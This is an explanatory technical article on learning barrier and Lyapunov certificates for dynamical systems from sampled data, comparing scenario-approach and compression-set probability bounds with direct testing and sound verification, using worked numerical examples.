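# Learning barrier and Lyapunov certificates from data: scenario guarantees and sound verification

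## What certificates prove and what samples can say about them

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, such as a heated room, a motor, or a drone together with its flight software. Before trusting such a system, engineers usually want to know whether it can ever enter a forbidden state and whether it settles where it should. They can check this for one run at a time by simulating the system, or use a certificate to prove it for all runs at once without computing any trajectories. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. If these numbers satisfy a few inequalities at every relevant state, the system has the desired property.

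Checking the inequalities at every relevant state is difficult because there are infinitely many such states. One of the inequalities also involves the next state, so checking it requires knowing the rule of motion. When that rule is unknown or contains a large neural network, researchers often check the inequalities at a finite number of sampled states and then work out what the results imply about the states they did not sample.

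### Barrier certificates

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2, …. The state x(k) is a list of n real numbers in a state space X, and the system moves by the rule x(k+1) = f(x(k)). The initial set X_I contains the states where the system may start, and the unsafe set X_U contains the states it must avoid. A trajectory is the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … that follows from one initial state.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state, with two levels η < γ, such that

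- B(x) ≤ η at every state in X_I,
- B(x) ≥ γ at every state in X_U,
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state in X.

These conditions guarantee safety. A trajectory that starts in X_I begins with B at most η, and B never increases while the trajectory stays in X. Every unsafe state has B at least γ, which is greater than η, so the trajectory never reaches one.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced these functions to safety verification; researchers had earlier used them to validate nonlinear models. Most rival methods computed the set of states a system can reach, and the barrier conditions make that computation unnecessary. The paper works in continuous time, where the third condition concerns the time derivative of B. It also shows that requiring the decrease at every state, rather than only where B is zero, makes the set of valid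 certificates convex, so any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid. The sample-size formula given later depends on this convexity.

A looser version, given in the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), lets B increase by up to c per step. After k steps B is at most η + ck, so the system is safe over a horizon of T steps if η + cT < γ. With c = 0 the horizon is unlimited. In either version, failing to find a barrier certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

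### Lyapunov functions

Stability concerns an equilibrium, a state that f maps to itself, which we take to be 0. A Lyapunov function V is continuous, zero at 0 and positive at every other state, and it never increases along trajectories, meaning V(f(x)) ≤ V(x). *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves that such a function makes the equilibrium stable, so trajectories that start close enough to 0 stay as close to it as one likes. If V strictly decreases at every state other than 0, trajectories that start nearby also converge to 0.

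The proof is short when X is closed and bounded and f is continuous and maps X into itself. For any radius r > 0, let a > 0 be the smallest value of V among the states at distance r or more from 0. A trajectory that starts with V below a keeps V below a, so it stays within distance r of 0, which gives stability. For convergence, note that V falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit ℓ. If ℓ were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states with V ≥ ℓ. This set is closed and excludes 0, so the one-step drop V(x) − V(f(x)) has a smallest value m > 0 on it. V would then fall by at least m at each step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V tends to 0, and the state does too.

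### An example with one variable

Let x be a single number, let X be the interval from −1.9 to 1.9, and let f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x². The system may start anywhere between −1 and 1, and the states from 1.5 upwards are unsafe. Try V(x) = x². Since f(x) = x(0.5 + 0.25x),

V(f(x)) = x² (0.5 + 0.25x)²,

and on X the factor 0.5 + 0.25x lies between 0.025 and 0.975. V therefore shrinks at every state except 0, and every trajectory converges. From x = 1 the system moves to 0.75, then 0.516, then 0.324, while V goes from 1 to 0.563, 0.266 and 0.105.

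The same function is also a barrier certificate. Its largest value on the initial set is η = 1, and its smallest on the unsafe set is γ = 2.25. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions through its level sets. The gap of 1.25 also leaves room for error, so if V could rise by 0.01 per step, the system would still be safe for any horizon shorter than 125 steps.

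If the state space is extended to run from −1.9 to 2.1, the factor reaches 1 at x = 2 and exceeds 1 above that, so V rises there. From 2.05 the system moves to 2.076 and then to 2.115, which is outside the state space. The states from 2 to 2.1 form the violation set of V, the set where its inequalities fail. This set has length 0.1 and the state space has length 4, so the violation probability, the chance that a state drawn uniformly at random falls in the violation set, is 2.5%.

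Someone who does not know f can test V at random states. With 100 uniform draws, there is an 8% chance (0.975 to the power 100) that none lands in the violation set, so V appears valid. With 1,000 draws, the chance falls to about one in a hundred billion. The larger sample makes the tester far more likely to find a violation, but it does not change V.

### Why samples, and samples of what

Only the last of the three barrier inequalities involves f, so anyone who knows the initial and unsafe sets can check the other two without running the system. When f is a known polynomial, Prajna and Jadbabaie could search for a polynomial B by convex optimisation and get a proof. This does not work when f is unknown, because there is no formula to put into the third inequality. One can fit a model and certify that instead, but Samari and colleagues warn that the mismatch between the model and the true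 system is hard to quantify.

Neural networks make verification difficult even when the system is fully known. The controller may be a network, which makes f complicated, or the certificate may be one, because networks can represent far more functions than polynomials of a fixed degree. Dawson and colleagues describe the usual training procedure, which samples states at random, measures how much the certificate's inequalities are violated at each, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average violation. For an inverted pendulum, a standard toy problem in control, they used 10,000 sampled states and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. If the average violation reaches zero, the inequalities hold at the sampled states, but Dawson and colleagues stress that there is only statistical evidence about the states in between.

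In optimisation theory, the robust program minimises a number μ over the certificate parameters, provided that no inequality fails by more than μ at any state. If the minimum μ is zero or below, the certificate is valid. The scenario program is the same except that it imposes the inequality on the dynamics only at N random samples. A computer can solve it because f enters only through recorded data. But its μ bounds violations of that inequality only at the samples, so the certificate could still fail elsewhere.

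The guarantee that samples can give about a certificate depends on what a sample is. One option is to draw a state x anywhere in X, run the system for one step from there and record the pair (x, f(x)). The violation probability then measures a share of the state space, and connecting that share to trajectories requires further argument. Another option, used in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), is to draw an initial state from X_I and record the whole trajectory up to the horizon T. Each new sample is then a new run of the system, so a bound on the chance that a new run breaks the certificate's conditions is also a bound on the chance that the run is unsafe.

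In the stretched example, the violation probability is 2.5% for uniformly drawn pairs but zero for trajectories that start between −1 and 1, because none of them comes near 2. The probability can also be higher for trajectories than for uniformly drawn pairs, when the violation set occupies a tiny share of the state space but every trajectory passes through it.

Recording pairs requires placing the system in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on hardware. Recording whole trajectories requires only ordinary starting states, but successive states of one run are not independent, so a run of 100 steps counts as one sample. Both methods require restarting the system for every sample, and Samari and colleagues think this kind of sampling mainly suits simulators.

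### How many samples

The calculation in the example is enough for a function that was fixed before any data were drawn. If the function's violation probability exceeds ε, then N independent samples all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. This calculation doesn't apply to a learned certificate, because the optimiser chose it to pass on these same samples. With enough adjustable parameters, it might pass on almost any samples and fail between them, so a bound for learned certificates has to account for the parameters.

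Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the price for convex problems. Let d be the number of optimisation variables, with μ among them, and let the constraint be convex in these variables for every possible sample. If

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β, the solution of the scenario program has a violation probability of at most ε. The bound holds for every sampling distribution. It needs independent samples but no smoothness of f.

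The two small numbers in a scenario guarantee refer to different random events. The violation level ε is an upper bound on the probability that one new sample, drawn after the certificate is finished, falls in the violation set. The bound's practical meaning depends on the sampling distribution. Campi and colleagues note that this distribution sometimes describes how often situations occur and sometimes only how much weight the designer gives them. If a designer samples states uniformly for convenience, ε = 0.01 means that the violation set fills at most one per cent of the state space by volume, which is not a failure rate in service.

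A randomly drawn data set can be unrepresentative; in the extreme case, all N samples could be identical. The optimiser may then return a certificate that fails with probability far above ε, and the data would not reveal it. The probability of drawing a data set that yields a certificate with failure probability above ε is at most β, and 1 − β is called the confidence.

With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and three variables, the formula gives 200 × (23.03 + 3), or 5,206 samples. Campi and colleagues used this number to design a device that cancels noise in a system with uncertain parameters, and the device met its computed noise limit for all but at most 1% of the possible parameter values. Going from β = 10⁻¹⁰ to β = 10⁻²⁰ raises the requirement to 9,811 samples, less than double. Cutting ε to 0.001 multiplies the requirement by ten. The number of samples grows slowly as β shrinks because β is inside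 a logarithm, so authors can choose values of β that are zero for all practical purposes.

The formula applies to barrier certificates when B is a weighted sum of fixed functions, because the inequalities are then linear in the weights. A polynomial of degree four in two state variables has 15 weights. Samari and colleagues' formulation adds the two levels, the slack c and two auxiliary variables, which brings d to 20 and raises N to 8,606 for the same ε and β. The number of state variables affects N only through the number of weights.

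Scenario bounds that require convexity do not apply to a neural certificate, because its inequalities are not convex in the network's weights. Bounds for neural certificates depend instead on the size of a compression set, a subset of the samples from which training returns the same certificate as it does from all of them. The theory is still developing, and Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) treat the reliability of a design based on finitely many observations as the central question of a large and active literature.

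### Three kinds of guarantee

Work on learned certificates arrives at guarantees of three kinds, which authors do not always keep apart in their abstracts.

1. **Valid except with probability ε on a new sample.** With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε.
2. **Valid everywhere with confidence 1 − β.** Except for an unlucky draw of the data, the violation set is empty.
3. **Valid everywhere for a given model.** The violation set is empty, and no probability enters.

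The scenario bound gives a guarantee that allows a violation probability of up to ε. An early application to safety is *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019), which uses linear programming to compute "PAC (probably approximately correct) barrier certificates". Such a guarantee is attractive because it requires few assumptions about the system. But no finite number of samples brings ε to zero, and the bound does not show where the violation set lies, so the set could consist of exactly the rare states that an engineer worries about.

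Removing ε requires information about the states between the samples, usually a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on how fast a function changes per unit of distance. It lets a margin at the samples extend to nearby states. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023) used this approach to verify the safety of a room-temperature system, a jet engine compressor and a DC motor from data, each with a stated confidence. A confidence of 0.99 means that the procedure, repeated on fresh data, would wrongly declare a certificate valid at most one time in a hundred, not that the motor is safe with probability 0.99. Replacing random draws with a regular grid removes β as well. The guarantee still depends on the Lipschitz constant, and if that is too small, the conclusion can be false however many samples there are.

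Sound verification gives a guarantee that involves no probability, because it accepts a certificate only if its inequalities hold at every state of the model. One tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. The user runs it to look for a state where an inequality fails. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, the procedure that Dawson and colleagues describe adds this counterexample to the training data and restarts the search for a certificate. Another tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

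Both tools need a model, and the proof covers the physical system only as far as the model describes it. When the form of the equations is known but their coefficients are not, a single sufficiently varied trajectory can supply the model. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses data this way to identify the system and an SMT solver to check the certificate. Its certificates may rise for a few steps as long as they have no net rise over every k steps, which makes them easier to find.

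Random noise in the system adds another probability. A stochastic barrier certificate that is valid at every state proves only a lower bound on the safety probability, which is the chance that a trajectory avoids the unsafe set over the horizon. Because this chance comes from noise during the run, it would remain below one even if ε and β were both zero.

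## A neural barrier certificate learned from 1,000 trajectories

Suppose nobody knows the rule f, but an engineer can start the system from random initial states and record each run. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) train a neural network on such recordings until it satisfies the barrier conditions on them, and then bound the probability that a new trajectory breaks those conditions. The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a second data set for validation. This journal version changes parts of the algorithm in the earlier preprint and reports somewhat different figures. The figures below come from the journal version unless the text mentions the preprint.

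### Barrier conditions for a finite horizon

The certificate V has its threshold at zero. For a horizon of T steps, it must satisfy

- V(x) ≤ 0 at every state in X_I,
- V(x) > 0 at every state in X_U,
- V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < G/T at every step k = 0, …, T − 1 of every trajectory that starts in X_I,

where G is the lowest value of V on the unsafe set minus its highest value on the initial set. V may therefore rise along a trajectory, as long as each rise is smaller than G/T. This is the earlier barrier condition with slack c, with c as large as the horizon allows.

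The limit on the rise applies only along trajectories from X_I, so V is unconstrained at states those trajectories never visit. But the limit applies to each step separately, so it is stricter than safety. If V rises by more than G/T in one step and falls back in the next, the trajectory breaks the condition even if it is safe. The probability of breaking the conditions can therefore be well above the probability of being unsafe.

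Rickard and colleagues write similar conditions for two other properties. Reachability means every trajectory enters a goal set within T steps. Its certificate must fall by a minimum amount per step until it drops below a threshold, which it can do only inside the goal set. Reach-while-avoid combines reachability with safety.

### What training minimises

The loss, which training drives towards zero, has an unsampled part and a sampled part. The unsampled part concerns the initial and unsafe sets, which the engineer knows, so computing it does not require running the system. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), a companion paper, gives this part for safety as the average of max{0, V(x)} over a grid of points in the initial set X_I, plus the average of max{0, δ − V(x)} over a grid of points in the unsafe set X_U, where δ is a margin.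 It equals zero when V is at most 0 at every grid point in X_I and at least δ at every grid point in X_U.

The sampled part needs a recorded trajectory ξ. It is

max{0, max over k of [V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k))] − G/T},

the amount by which the largest one-step rise exceeds the limit, or zero if no rise exceeds it.

Networks are usually trained on the average loss, so every sample affects the weights, and removing any one would slightly change the final network. The only compression set would then be the whole data set, which gives no guarantee. Rickard and colleagues instead minimise the worst loss over the trajectories, using an algorithm in which most trajectories never influence the weights.

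### The training algorithm

The algorithm keeps a set C of the trajectories that have influenced the weights so far.

1. Choose the initial weights without looking at the data, and start with C empty.
2. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the unsampled part of the loss is zero.
3. Find the trajectories whose loss is at least as high as the worst loss in C. In the first round C is empty, so the trajectory with the worst loss of all goes into C and determines the first step.
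4. In later rounds, compare the gradients of these trajectories with the gradient of the worst trajectory in C. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. If one of the trajectories has a non-zero gradient at a right angle or more to that of the worst trajectory in C, add it to C and take a step that lowers its loss. If several qualify, use the one with the highest loss.
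5. If none qualifies, take a step that lowers the loss of the worst trajectory in C.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the best value so far of the worst loss in C stops improving by more than a fixed tolerance. Return the weights and C, together with the trajectory that has the worst loss in the whole data set.

Even if a trajectory outside C has a higher loss than any in C, the algorithm doesn't add it as long as lowering the loss of C's worst trajectory also lowers the loss of the one outside. The algorithm adds it only when lowering the two losses requires conflicting changes to the weights, which keeps C small.

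C is a compression set because training on C alone repeats the same steps. Any trajectory the full run added is in C, so the rerun selects it at the same point, and the rerun finds no conflicting trajectory whenever the full run found none. In the preprint, the stopping rule measured progress by the worst loss over all the data, which a rerun on C cannot always reproduce, so the two runs could stop at different rounds. The journal version uses the loss over C, which is the same in both runs.

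The algorithm can stop with a positive loss, which means V still breaks a condition on some recorded trajectory. An outer loop then removes C from the data and trains again on what remains, starting from the latest weights. The loop repeats this until the worst remaining loss is zero. The removed trajectories count towards the compression set, because without them the loop would have run differently. Discarding data therefore makes the conditions easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee. In the worst case, the loop discards every trajectory and the bound on the violation probability is 1.

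### How the size of the compression set gives ε

Let k be the size of the final compression set. The theorem states that, with confidence at least 1 − β, a new trajectory breaks the property with probability at most ε(k, β, N). For k < N, this ε is the solution between k/N and 1 of

(β/2N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} [C(m,k)/C(N,k)] (1 − ε)^{m−N} + (β/6N) Σ_{m=N+1}^{4N} [C(m,k)/C(N,k)] (1 − ε)^{m−N} = 1,

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, solving the equation numerically gives these values.

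| Size of compression set | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Neither the number of weights nor the number of state variables appears in the equation. This is the main difference from the convex formula in the previous section, where N grows with the number of optimisation variables. However, k is known only after training, so an engineer cannot choose ε in advance and compute the number of trajectories needed.

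The proof starts from a new trajectory that violates V's conditions. If this trajectory had been in the data, V would have had a positive loss on it, so the algorithm would not have returned V and the compression set would have been different. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability that one more trajectory changes the compression set, which Campi and Garatti (2023) bounded with the equation above.

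A simpler calculation shows why the size of the compression set matters. If V is trained on N + 1 trajectories and the last one is not in the compression set, training without it gives the same V, which satisfies the conditions on that trajectory. So a certificate trained on the first N trajectories can fail on the last one only if it belongs to the compression set of all N + 1. Since all the trajectories come from the same distribution, the last is as likely to belong as any other, and the probability that it does is the average size of the compression set divided by N + 1. With an average size of 20 and 1,001 trajectories, the average probability of failure is therefore at most 2%. The theorem gives 5.3% because its bound has to hold for all but a fraction β of possible data sets, rather than on average.

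The same reasoning works after some trajectories are discarded. The outer loop stops only when every remaining trajectory has zero loss, so a new trajectory that breaks V's conditions would have kept the loop running if it had been in the data.

The theorem has three assumptions besides independent sampling. First, no single trajectory may have positive probability, which holds when initial states come from a continuous distribution. Second, if a subset is not a compression set for some data, adding another trajectory must not turn it into one. Third, if a subset remains a compression set when each of several extra trajectories is added on its own, it must remain one when they are all added together. Rickard and colleagues prove that their algorithm satisfies the second and third assumptions. They also note that the theorem covers systems with random noise if the sampling distribution includes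 the noise in each run.

### Results on a two-dimensional system

The benchmark has two state variables and the rule

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) − 0.05 x₂(k),
x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + 0.05 (x₁(k) − x₂(k)).

The certificate is a network with two hidden layers of five units each and 51 weights in total. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps with β = 10⁻⁵. They repeated each experiment five times with new data, and the table gives the averages. The table's last two columns give results for a direct test, which checks the same trajectories for the property without building a certificate.

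| Property | ε with certificate | Computing time | ε from direct test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0.026 | 4.6 hours | 0.018 | 2.5 seconds |
| Safety | 0.052 | 2.2 hours | 0.018 | 7 seconds |
| Reach-while-avoid | 0.037 | 5.6 hours | 0.018 | 7 seconds |

The preprint's bounds with a certificate were 0.026, 0.044 and 0.035. None of the certificates failed on additional trajectories generated to check the results, and none of those trajectories violated the property itself.

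The equation above gives a compression set of about 20 trajectories for a bound of 0.052, and four or five for a bound of 0.026. The safety bound also varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.017, because different data led to compression sets of different sizes.

This system is easy because it is linear and its trajectories spiral into the origin. Rickard and colleagues point out that one can prove it safe outright. The true probability of an unsafe run is therefore zero, and the whole 5.2% comes from learning the certificate from only 1,000 trajectories. The safety problem is still harder than it looks, because trajectories move towards the unsafe set before turning away, so V has little room between the trajectories and that set. On an eight-variable system whose trajectories stay far from the unsafe set, training took less than a second.

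### Testing safety directly

The direct test is much simpler. Run the system N times, count the unsafe trajectories, and compute an upper confidence limit for the probability of an unsafe run. If no run is unsafe, the limit ε solves

(1 − ε)^N = β,

as in the earlier calculation for a function fixed in advance. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 0.0114.

The preprint's table accordingly gives 0.011, but its text gives 0.01825, which comes from replacing β with β/N in the formula. The journal version also uses β/N, so its table gives 0.018. Dividing by N is unnecessary here because the property is fixed before the data are collected, and the limit computed with β is the standard one for an unknown proportion, valid for any number of failures. The certificate's 0.052 should therefore be compared with 0.011, and its result is worse by a wider margin than the journal's table suggests.

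The difference is larger when some trajectories are unsafe. Rickard and colleagues enlarged the benchmark's unsafe set so that some sampled trajectories entered it. In new runs, about 1.1% of trajectories were unsafe. The direct test gave a bound of 0.042 in about three seconds, while the certificate gave a bound of 0.388 after five hours. In the preprint, the corresponding figures were 1.3%, 0.038 and 0.387.

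A bound of 0.388 implies that roughly 300 of the 1,000 trajectories ended up in the compression set, although only about 11 of them would have been unsafe. The outer loop removes the whole set C each time, including safe trajectories that influenced the weights, and repeats until V satisfies its conditions on the remaining trajectories. Rickard and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that this guarantee is not tight, and suggested that more samples and more discarding could improve it but would take longer to compute. The method still returned a certificate, even though no barrier certificate in the usual sense exists for this system, because some trajectories from the initial set are unsafe.

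### What the certificate adds

If the only question is how likely the next run is to be unsafe, the direct test is better in every respect measured here. Rickard and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that a certificate is interesting in itself because it translates a property of whole trajectories into a function of the state. They also say that certificates could help in designing controllers, which they leave to future work.

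The direct test produces one number, whereas V can be evaluated at any state during a run, so an operator could watch whether it is rising faster than G/T. A controller could also choose actions that keep V low. But such a controller would change the system's trajectories, and ε applies only to trajectories from the distribution that supplied the data. The certificate would still be useful for designing the controller, but to get a guarantee, the engineer would have to collect new runs with that controller and compute a new bound from them.

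Even someone who wants a certificate can avoid the compression bound by training on some trajectories and testing on others. Rickard and colleagues mention this approach and count it as an advantage of their own method that it doesn't need a separate validation set. With 1,000 trajectories, one could train on 500 and check V's conditions on the other 500. If V passes on all of them, solving (1 − ε)^500 = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 0.023, which is lower than all three certificate bounds in the table. The benchmark certificates would probably have passed, since they had no failures on new trajectories, although training on half the data might have made them slightly worse.

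Splitting the data also allows any training method, including ordinary training on the average loss, because the test does not depend on how V was trained. At these values of N and β, the compression bound is lower than 0.023 only when the compression set has about three members or fewer. However, the compression approach can use all the data for training, which matters when trajectories are hard to collect and the problem is easy enough for a few of them to determine V.

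### Conditions checked only on a grid

The theorem assumes that the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets hold at every state. Training checks them only at a finite set of points, which Rickard and colleagues consider dense enough for an accurate approximation. The probabilistic guarantee does not cover the states between these points, because the points are not random samples of the system's behaviour and the 1,000 trajectories do not bound V between them.

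The one-variable example of the previous section shows how this could go wrong. Let V(x) = x² − 1, which puts the threshold at zero, and let T = 100. The unsafe set starts at 1.5, where V equals 1.25. Suppose the grid's first point in the unsafe set is 1.52, where V is about 1.31. Training would then use G = 1.31 instead of 1.25 and allow V to rise by 0.0131 per step. Over 100 steps, V could climb from 0 to just below 1.31. The trajectory would then reach an unsafe state just below 1.52 while satisfying every condition checked in training.

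Including the boundary in the grid fixes this example, but a neural network V can still dip between grid points anywhere inside the unsafe set. If the gradient of V has length at most M_V and every state in a set is within distance r of a grid point, then V at any state differs from its value at the nearest grid point by at most M_V r, provided the bound holds along the line between them. A margin larger than M_V r at the grid points would therefore prove the condition on the whole set. The safety loss includes a margin δ on the unsafe set but none on the initial set, and the training does not enforce any relation between δ and the slope of V.

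This gap is much easier to close than the one in the dynamics. V is a known function with 51 weights, and the initial and unsafe sets are known, so an SMT solver or bound propagation could check both conditions without knowing f. For the two-dimensional benchmark, plots of V show its zero level set running between the initial and unsafe sets, which is reasonable evidence that the conditions hold. The eight-variable system can't be plotted this way, and checking a dense grid in eight dimensions takes a lot of computation.

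If the conditions on the sets fail somewhere, the theorem bounds only the probability that V rises too fast along a new trajectory, not the probability of an unsafe run. The direct test is unaffected because it does not use V, so it makes sense to report both.

### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, but a recording contains the state only at certain moments, so a trajectory could enter the unsafe set and leave it again between two recorded states. The theorem above does not rule this out, because it concerns only recorded trajectories.

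Rickard and colleagues deal with this by making the rise condition stricter. In continuous time, V's rate of change must stay below G/T at every moment. They compute the average rate between successive recorded states and require it to stay below G/T − d, where

d = τ M_f (M_V L_f + M_f L_V).

Here τ is the longest time between consecutive recordings, M_f is an upper bound on the system's speed, L_f is a Lipschitz constant of f, M_V is the bound on V's gradient, and L_V is a Lipschitz constant of that gradient.

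V's rate of change at a state is its gradient multiplied by the velocity f, and the bracketed expression in the formula bounds how fast this product changes with distance. The state moves at most τM_f between two recordings, so the rate at any moment between them differs from the average rate by at most d. If the average is below G/T − d, the rate is below G/T throughout, and the same ε applies to the whole continuous trajectory.

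If, for example, all four constants equal 1 and the recordings are 0.01 seconds apart, then d = 0.02. With G = 1 and a horizon of 5 seconds, the limit on the average rate falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Recording twice as often would halve d.

The constants L_f and M_f describe the unknown dynamics, so the continuous version requires some knowledge of them, which makes the method less attractive. The constants of V are available once training ends, but d is needed during training to decide when to stop. We can either recompute d at every round or bound it in advance over a range of possible weights. The second is faster but gives a larger d.

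On a two-variable model of a jet engine with a horizon of 5, the method used 1,000 trajectories and about six minutes of computation to obtain ε = 0.015 with confidence 0.99. The approach of Nejati and colleagues needed 257,149 pairs of states and took 14 times as long on the same model, but its certificate holds at every state with the same confidence. Rickard and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from data, using a method guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With finitely many samples, an estimate may be too low, which makes d too small, and neither ε nor β accounts for this error.

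### A barrier function fixed in advance

Much of the difficulty so far comes from learning V and testing it on the same data, and that part disappears if the engineer already has a candidate function. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) assumes a function h such that the system is safe as long as h stays at or above zero, which is the reverse of V's sign. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, h can be any function that is negative wherever there is an obstacle. The dynamics and the controller may both be unknown, and the controller may depend on parameters such as the location of a goal, which the tester draws at random together with the initial state.

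The only thing left to learn is a number γ, which measures how quickly the system may approach the boundary of the safe set. For each recorded transition from x(k) to x(k+1), Akella and Ames impose

h(x(k+1)) ≥ γ |h(x(k))|

and then look for the largest γ that satisfies all these constraints. This is a linear program with one variable, and its solution is simply the smallest ratio h(x(k+1)) / |h(x(k))| in the data. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the worst transition, γ is 0.8. If γ is negative, some recorded state has a negative h, and the tester has a counterexample.

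With one variable, the exact scenario bound limits the probability of drawing data that yield a γ with a violation probability above ε to (1 − ε)^N. Setting this bound equal to 10⁻⁵ for N = 1,000 gives ε = 0.0114, the same value as the direct test. The values match because γ is non-negative exactly when every recorded next state has h ≥ 0, so the method is in effect a direct test that also measures how close the system came to the boundary.

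However, the N samples have to be independent, and Akella and Ames sample transitions rather than trajectories. They equate the probability of drawing a bad transition with the probability of drawing a trajectory that contains one, but the two can differ greatly. If one trajectory in ten contains a single bad transition among its 100 transitions, the probability that a randomly chosen transition is bad is only 1 in 1,000. Counting each trajectory as one sample, with its smallest ratio as the constraint, avoids the problem and leaves the formula unchanged.

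Akella and Ames applied their method to the Robotarium, a test bed for small mobile robots, and to a four-legged robot moving among other agents. The Robotarium's simulator passed, but the hardware produced counterexamples.

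## Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics learned from trajectories

The compression bound holds only for a training algorithm whose output depends on only a small subset of the trajectories. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the violation probability for any training algorithm, as long as the finished certificate satisfies its inequality with a margin on every training trajectory. This bound depends on the number of parameters instead of the size of a compression set. The paper also describes what stability guarantee remains if a Lyapunov function fails on a small set of initial states.

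### Training with a margin

The system moves in continuous time with unknown velocity f(x). The engineer draws N initial states independently, records the trajectory from each, and uses the recorded states and velocities to compute V̇, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. The aim is V̇ ≤ −λV for some decay rate λ > 0, so that V falls at least as fast as e^(−λt).

For a trajectory that starts at ξ, let

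h(ξ, V) = max over t of [V̇(x(t)) + λV(x(t))].

The inequality holds along the whole trajectory exactly when h(ξ, V) ≤ 0. Boffi and colleagues look for a V, within a chosen class of functions, that satisfies

h(ξᵢ, V) ≤ −γ for i = 1, …, N,

where γ > 0 is a margin. The violation probability is the chance that h(ξ, V) > 0 for a new initial state ξ. One bad moment turns the whole trajectory into a violation.

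### Why passing with a margin carries over to new trajectories

The (1 − ε)^N calculation does not apply to the learned V because V was not fixed in advance. The margin, however, lets us compare V with functions that were fixed in advance.

Suppose V has k parameters, which lie in a ball of radius B, and moving them by a distance s changes h by at most Ls on any trajectory. Before seeing any data, we can choose a finite list of reference functions such that every V in the class has a reference whose h is within γ/2 of its own. A list of (1 + 4LB/γ)^k functions is long enough. If the learned V passes all N samples with margin γ, its reference passes them with margin γ/2. If V also fails on more than a fraction ε of new trajectories, its reference misses the margin γ/2 on more than a fraction ε of them. Each reference with that defect passes N samples with probability below (1 − ε)^N, so the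 chance that any of them does is at most the length of the list times (1 − ε)^N. Setting this product to at most β gives

ε = (1/N) [k ln(1 + 4LB/γ) + ln(1/β)].

With no margin, the references would have to match V exactly, and no finite list could do that.

The proof in Boffi and colleagues is more general. It uses the Rademacher complexity of the function class, which is how well functions in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the N trajectories. For k parameters, this complexity is at most of order √(k/N). The bound on the violation probability contains its square, so the bound falls as k/N up to logarithms, and it is also proportional to 1/γ². The bound assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded region and that V meets the margin on all the data. For polynomial certificates of the form m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of d monomials and Q is a d × d matrix,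 the rate improves from d²/N to d/N.

These bounds require many trajectories. For the 51-weight network of the previous section, with LB/γ = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula above gives about 43,500 trajectories for ε = 0.01. With 1,000 trajectories, it gives only ε = 0.43. The theorem in the paper contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used directly to compute a number.

### What the tests found

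Boffi and colleagues measured the violation probability on new trajectories and reported upper limits with 99% confidence. Their first system was a damped pendulum, with 1,000 training trajectories of eight seconds each. The network had at least 1,200 weights, too many for a bound based on parameter counting to be useful. Over 30 repetitions with 1,000 test trajectories each, the median upper limit was 0.459%, which corresponds to no violations in the test. The 90th percentile was 1.163%, which corresponds to three.

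Checking states instead of trajectories gave a worse result. On a grid of 40,000 states, the inequality failed at 1.5% of them in the median repetition and at 3.7% at the 90th percentile. The grid included speeds up to twice as high as those in the initial set, so it contained states that the training trajectories never visited.

The learned function was still good enough for a control task. Boffi and colleagues used its gradient in a controller that learns to cancel an unknown disturbance. The simulated pendulum returned to rest even when they made the disturbance ten times stronger.

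The second system was a simulated four-legged robot with 16 state variables that had to recover its stance after a random push. With 50,000 training trajectories, the median upper limit was 1.11% on 10,000 separate test trajectories. When the researchers instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, the median limit was 1.99%.

### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function compares each trajectory with an equilibrium. A contraction metric compares trajectories with each other and shows that neighbouring ones converge. It assigns to each state x a positive definite matrix M(x), which measures the squared length of a small displacement δx as δxᵀM(x)δx. With J for the matrix of partial derivatives of f, the condition is

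JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ ⪯ −2λM,

where ⪯ means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. Every small displacement then shrinks at rate λ or faster.

The matrix J is unknown when f is unknown, so Boffi and colleagues start two trajectories very close together and treat their difference as δx. The function V(x, δx) = δxᵀM(x)δx then serves as a Lyapunov function for the pair, and the same training and bounds apply.

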